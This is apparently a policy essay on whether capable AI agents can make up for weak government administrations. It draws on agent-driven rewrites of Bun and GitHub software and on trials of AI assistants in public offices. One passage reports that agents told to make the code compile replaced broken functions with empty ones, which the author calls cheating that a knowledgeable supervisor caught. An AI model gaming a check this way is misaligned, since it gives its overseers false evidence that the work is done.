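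Few countries break the pattern, but those that do are useful to study. Ukraine has good shared systems and little compute. The United Arab Emirates has invested enormous sums in compute, and a study of how much its ministries use that compute would be a useful comparison. But the two countries also differ in size, form of government and whether they are at war, so comparisons within one country are more reliable.

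Ukraine would be an easy place to test whether strong digital foundations speed up AI adoption. Everyone who uses Diia.AI reaches the same assistant in the same app, so compute and access hardly vary between services. The assistant advises on over 200 services, but by May 2026 it could complete only a few. Researchers could list which of the 200 already drew on registers connected to Trembita before the assistant opened, then record when the assistant became able to complete each one. If it could complete the connected services much sooner, that would suggest the foundations sped up adoption. The ministry might have connected the popular services first, so the researchers would need to compare services with similar demand.

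A government with 200 similar local offices could test both limits at once by randomly dividing the offices into four groups of 50. One group would keep its existing tools, one would get ten times the token allowance, one would get a team of engineers and trainers for six months, and one would get both. The government should then use system logs to count the tasks staff complete with AI after the teams have left. The invented results below, in AI tasks per official per day, illustrate how to interpret the outcome.

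| What limits use | Existing tools | More tokens | Engineers and trainers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Compute | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Organization first, then compute | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Two hundred offices would be enough for the main question. The experiment could reliably detect an average effect of about 6 percentage points from either kind of help, if the share of staff who use AI each week has a standard deviation of 15 points across offices. Any extra effect from combining the two would have to be about 12 points to be detected as reliably. The government would also need to run the trial twice, once with chat assistants and once with agents, because what limits use may differ between them.

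## Can more capable models make up for weak administrations?

Weak administrations struggle to hire engineers and trainers. If AI agents can do the same work, an agency could rent the missing capacity along with the model. This is a serious challenge to the organizational view because the only disagreement is over whether governments' current lack of capacity will last.

More capable models might make up for weak administrations by doing much of the work that these administrations have not done. Connecting a model to an old case system is programming, and tidying scattered records is mostly reading and sorting. A capable model can also make sense of a vague request, so its users need less training. Models do all of this better each year. In Horowitz's terms, they would keep lowering *C*, the organizational capital that the technology demands, until even a weak agency had enough.

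In April 2025, Vaintrob expected better models to widen companies' lead over governments, because agents may be especially hard to deploy in government. Since then, companies have used agents to do in weeks the kind of work that governments have put off for decades.

### Two large programs, rewritten in weeks

Developers use Bun to run and package JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need a year. In May 2026 he made the move in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

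In the method described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern, and Claude saved the result as a guide. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece, and two others, who saw only the code and not the first agent's reasoning, looked for errors. Another agent made the corrections.

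None of the first draft worked. Agents fixed about 16,000 errors that kept it from compiling, then started on the tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new version once every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

The agents needed supervision. At first they overwrote one another's work. Later, when Sumner asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced some broken functions with empty ones. Each time, Sumner changed the instructions and restarted the process. The rewrite fixed 128 old faults and introduced 19 known new ones, which have since been fixed. Anthropic has shipped its coding tool on the new Bun since June.

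GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, which is separate from the Microsoft 365 Copilot office assistant. The work took about 14.5 weeks, cost roughly $120,000 in tokens, and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust that no human has read in full, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). Stephen Toub led it, while colleagues built the connections to other software and reviewed changes. GitHub moved the program in 128 batches and kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

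Both companies have a commercial interest in these stories, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, and GitHub sells Copilot. Vendors' estimates of what the work would otherwise have cost deserve more doubt than the dates and line counts. In *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, from the software industry newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, the writer finds it credible that the software company Asana moved its tests to a new system in two weeks, but thinks OpenAI inflated the $6 million it quoted as the cost of doing it by hand. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X and Discord as other companies rewriting large programs.

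Speed also makes it easier for a rewrite to keep up with changes to the program it replaces. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old program that the new one then has to match. This problem is severe for governments because benefit rates and tax rules change every year. A four-year rewrite has to absorb four sets of changes, while one that takes a few weeks could be finished between two budgets.

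Such a rewrite would also be affordable. Bun's rewrite used about $165,000 worth of tokens at list prices, or 31 cents per line of old code. At that rate, rewriting a hypothetical benefits system of 10 million lines would cost about $3 million and use about 120 billion tokens, not counting text that the agents reread from storage. Those tokens would take up four months of the invented agency's allowance of a billion tokens a day, so an agency that solved its shortage of programmers this way could run into its compute limit instead.

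### What a benefits system lacks

No government seems to have published a comparable rewrite of one of its core systems, though governments have plenty of candidates. A Microsoft job advertisement set the goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines in a month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Van Deursen admires the ambition but calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernize systems of several million lines in months. Van Deursen knows too many board members, including some in government, who would love to believe it. Bun and GitHub have since come fairly close to that pace on programs of under a million lines. Their experience also shows what an old government system would need before agents could rewrite it.

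Bun had about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux. The tests were in a language that the rewrite didn't touch, so they worked on both versions and the agents could quickly learn whether their code was right. Old systems often have few tests, and the code may not show everything the system is supposed to do. Osmani (2026) explains in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that much of what matters in such systems is institutional knowledge or what other teams have come to expect. A caseworker may know, for instance, that a blank field on claims from before 1994 means "married".

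Agents can help build the missing tests. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Anthropic's coding tool that reads old code and writes out its behaviour as rules, each with a reference to the lines it came from. A person approves the plan before the rewriting starts. The tool then runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results. It also plants faults to see whether the tests catch them.

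A benefits agency could test a new payment system by running past claims through both it and the old one. If the agency ran 2 million claims and the results differed on 0.1%, staff would have to examine 2,000. At half an hour each, that would take 1,000 hours, or about six months' work for one person, which is a modest amount of work for a new payment system.

But the old system will have been wrong on some of those 2,000 claims. If it underpaid people for ten years, the agency has to decide whether to repay them, and whether the new system should repeat the mistake in the meantime. The agency can't settle either question by comparing the two programs. A perfect translation of Robodebt would have matched the original on every case and would still have been unlawful.

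Sumner also had the authority to adopt the new program and did so by pressing a button. An agency would first need a new security approval, and it would be replacing a system that people depend on for their rent. Anthropic writes that the worst outcome of a migration is now that engineers delete the new code and try again, which is true only until the new system starts paying people.

Finally, Sumner had written the first version of Bun and could tell when the agents were cheating. The agents replaced most of a year's work by three engineers, but they worked under someone who knew what the program should do. Many agencies have lost the people with that knowledge to retirement or to contractors. The rewrites are therefore good evidence that an agency needs far fewer engineers than it used to, but weaker evidence that it could manage with none. Finding one excellent engineer is easier than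 finding 30 average ones, although companies will pay the most to keep that engineer.

### What trials in public offices measured

Most officials do not write software, and the evidence about their work comes from trials of AI assistants. In the last three months of 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 government organizations. Its main finding, published in June 2025, was that users estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

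The UK's Department for Business and Trade evaluated 1,000 licences over the same months and found no robust evidence that the time staff saved made the department more productive. But measuring productivity wasn't the evaluation's main aim and the department collected little data on it, so there may still have been a gain. The department also watched staff do set tasks with and without the tool. Those using it wrote emails and summarized reports faster and better, though they saved very little time on emails. They made slides faster but worse, and were slower and less accurate at analysing data in spreadsheets.

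| Trial | Participants | Outcome measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 staff | Users' own estimates | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 licence holders, compared with staff without licences | Survey answers | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licence holders | Surveys, interviews and observed tasks | Better at some writing, worse at spreadsheets |
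| Colorado unemployment office | 8 caseworkers | Time per case and blind quality review | 4 seconds saved a case |

The time savings are largest in studies that relied on users' memory and smallest in studies that timed the work. The tools and jobs also differed, so part of this pattern may be coincidence. An agency that plans its staffing around savings of 26 minutes a day is relying on users' memory, the weakest kind of evidence in the table.

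These trials provide little evidence about agents. The UK departments tested a 2024 office assistant, and the Colorado office used a small model. Two of the evaluations came out in 2026 but tested those older tools, and there seems to be no published trial of a 2026 agent doing a public office's work. In addition, individual workers received AI tools while their office's systems stayed the same, so the trials did not test whether an agent can do the work of engineers the office lacks. Testing that would require counting how many cases an office completes correctly.

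*AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews, held between March and May 2025, with 15 AI and technology leaders from environmental, humanitarian and development organizations. Staff used AI on their own, but this did not become organizational practice. Interviewees blamed fragmented data, too little in-house expertise, inertia, ethical difficulties and dependence on vendors. AI agents could plausibly ease the first two, but they would do nothing for the ethical difficulties and would probably deepen the dependence on vendors. The sample is small, 11 of the 15 interviewees worked on the environment, and none of the organizations decides benefit claims. But like public agencies, some kept AI out of work that a better model could have done, because they feared losing the trust of the people they serve.

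### Why better models may not speed up organizations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, respond most directly to the idea that more capable models will remove these limits. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but argue that the pace of change in society depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on what models can do. Two of them made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that classes AI with electricity and the internet.

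Kapoor and colleagues do not treat the obstacles as permanent. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think the next question, which people often fail to ask, is how to make the trials faster without making them less safe. The equivalent question for government is which parts of a two-year security review protect anyone. On this view, reform loosens the limit, and better models make reform more worthwhile but do not bring it about.

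Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's quick progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and its progress on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. The Bun rewrite was unusually easy to verify because it came with 1.4 million automatic checks, while there are none for deciding how a benefits office should divide its work.

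Their argument has two weaknesses. The article, which announces a new research organization called STABL, states its thesis about organizational pace without testing it. Open-ended work can also become verifiable. Replacing an old payment system that has no tests looks open-ended until someone runs the old and new systems on the same 2 million past claims, which makes much of the task verifiable. The researchers plan to repeat their tests as models improve, which is sensible because one generation of agents' results on research papers are a poor guide to what the next generation can do in an office.

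### What an agent can do and what it cannot settle

The six steps from contract to checked results show where agents could replace people and where they could not.

| Step | An agent could | Someone with authority has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Compare offers and draft terms | Who may commit the money |
| Security approval | Write the documents and test for flaws | Who accepts the remaining risk |
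| Connection to case data | Write and test the interface | Who may see which records |
| Staff training | Answer questions as staff work | What staff may use the tool for |
| Redesigned work | Map the process and draft new forms | Who signs a decision, and whose job changes |
| Checking results | Compare drafts with past decisions | Which errors are acceptable, and who answers for them |

A model could give sensible answers to everything in the last column, but they would have no authority, because the law gives the decision to a particular office and a claimant who loses money can appeal to a tribunal that expects an official to account for what happened. The owner of a population register also has to agree before another agency can read it, even if an AI agent can write the code to connect the two systems in an afternoon.

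Governments set these rules and can change them, so the limit in the last column reflects choice as well as organization. A legislature could allow software to approve routine claims without an official's signature. This may be wise for claims the agency grants in full, since nobody needs to appeal those. Robodebt shows that a determined government can also hand such decisions to software without changing the law first.

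Agents can lengthen the wait for the steps that people still do. Suppose an agency's security office reviews 10 new systems a month and receives 10. Agents then help teams build and document systems so quickly that 30 arrive each month. After a year, 240 systems are waiting, which is two years of work at the office's current rate. The agency would be building more software, but each new tool would take longer to reach its staff. If the reviewers also used agents and worked three times as fast, no backlog would form, but the head of the security office would first have to trust an agent's reading of the evidence. For the public to benefit, the agency therefore needs both capable models and managers willing to rely on them.

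### Results that would count for each side

The clearest evidence in favour of the agents would be a government with few engineers using a small team to replace a core system, then running the new system for a year. The year should include at least one change in benefit rates, because a system that nobody on the staff understands may work until someone has to alter it. Independent auditors would also need to find no more errors in a sample of the new system's decisions than in a sample of the old system's.

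Comparisons between agencies would be more informative than a single success. Suppose a well-run agency uses AI for 30% of the tasks where it could, a badly run one does so for 10%, and both then get the same AI agents at the same price.

| A year later | Well-run agency | Badly run agency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If agents make up for weak organization | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| If organization still sets the pace | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

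The gap would start at 20 points, so the two views predict that it would move in opposite directions. Researchers would have to rate the agencies before agents were introduced and check that the better agency had not run out of suitable tasks, since that would close the gap without help from the agents.

Project records could settle part of the question sooner. An agency could log the day an agent finishes a working, tested piece of software and the day staff first use it. If months regularly pass between the two because the software needs a signature or permission to read a register, a better model will not shorten the delay. If the delay is mostly because the software does not yet work well enough, the next model might shorten it.
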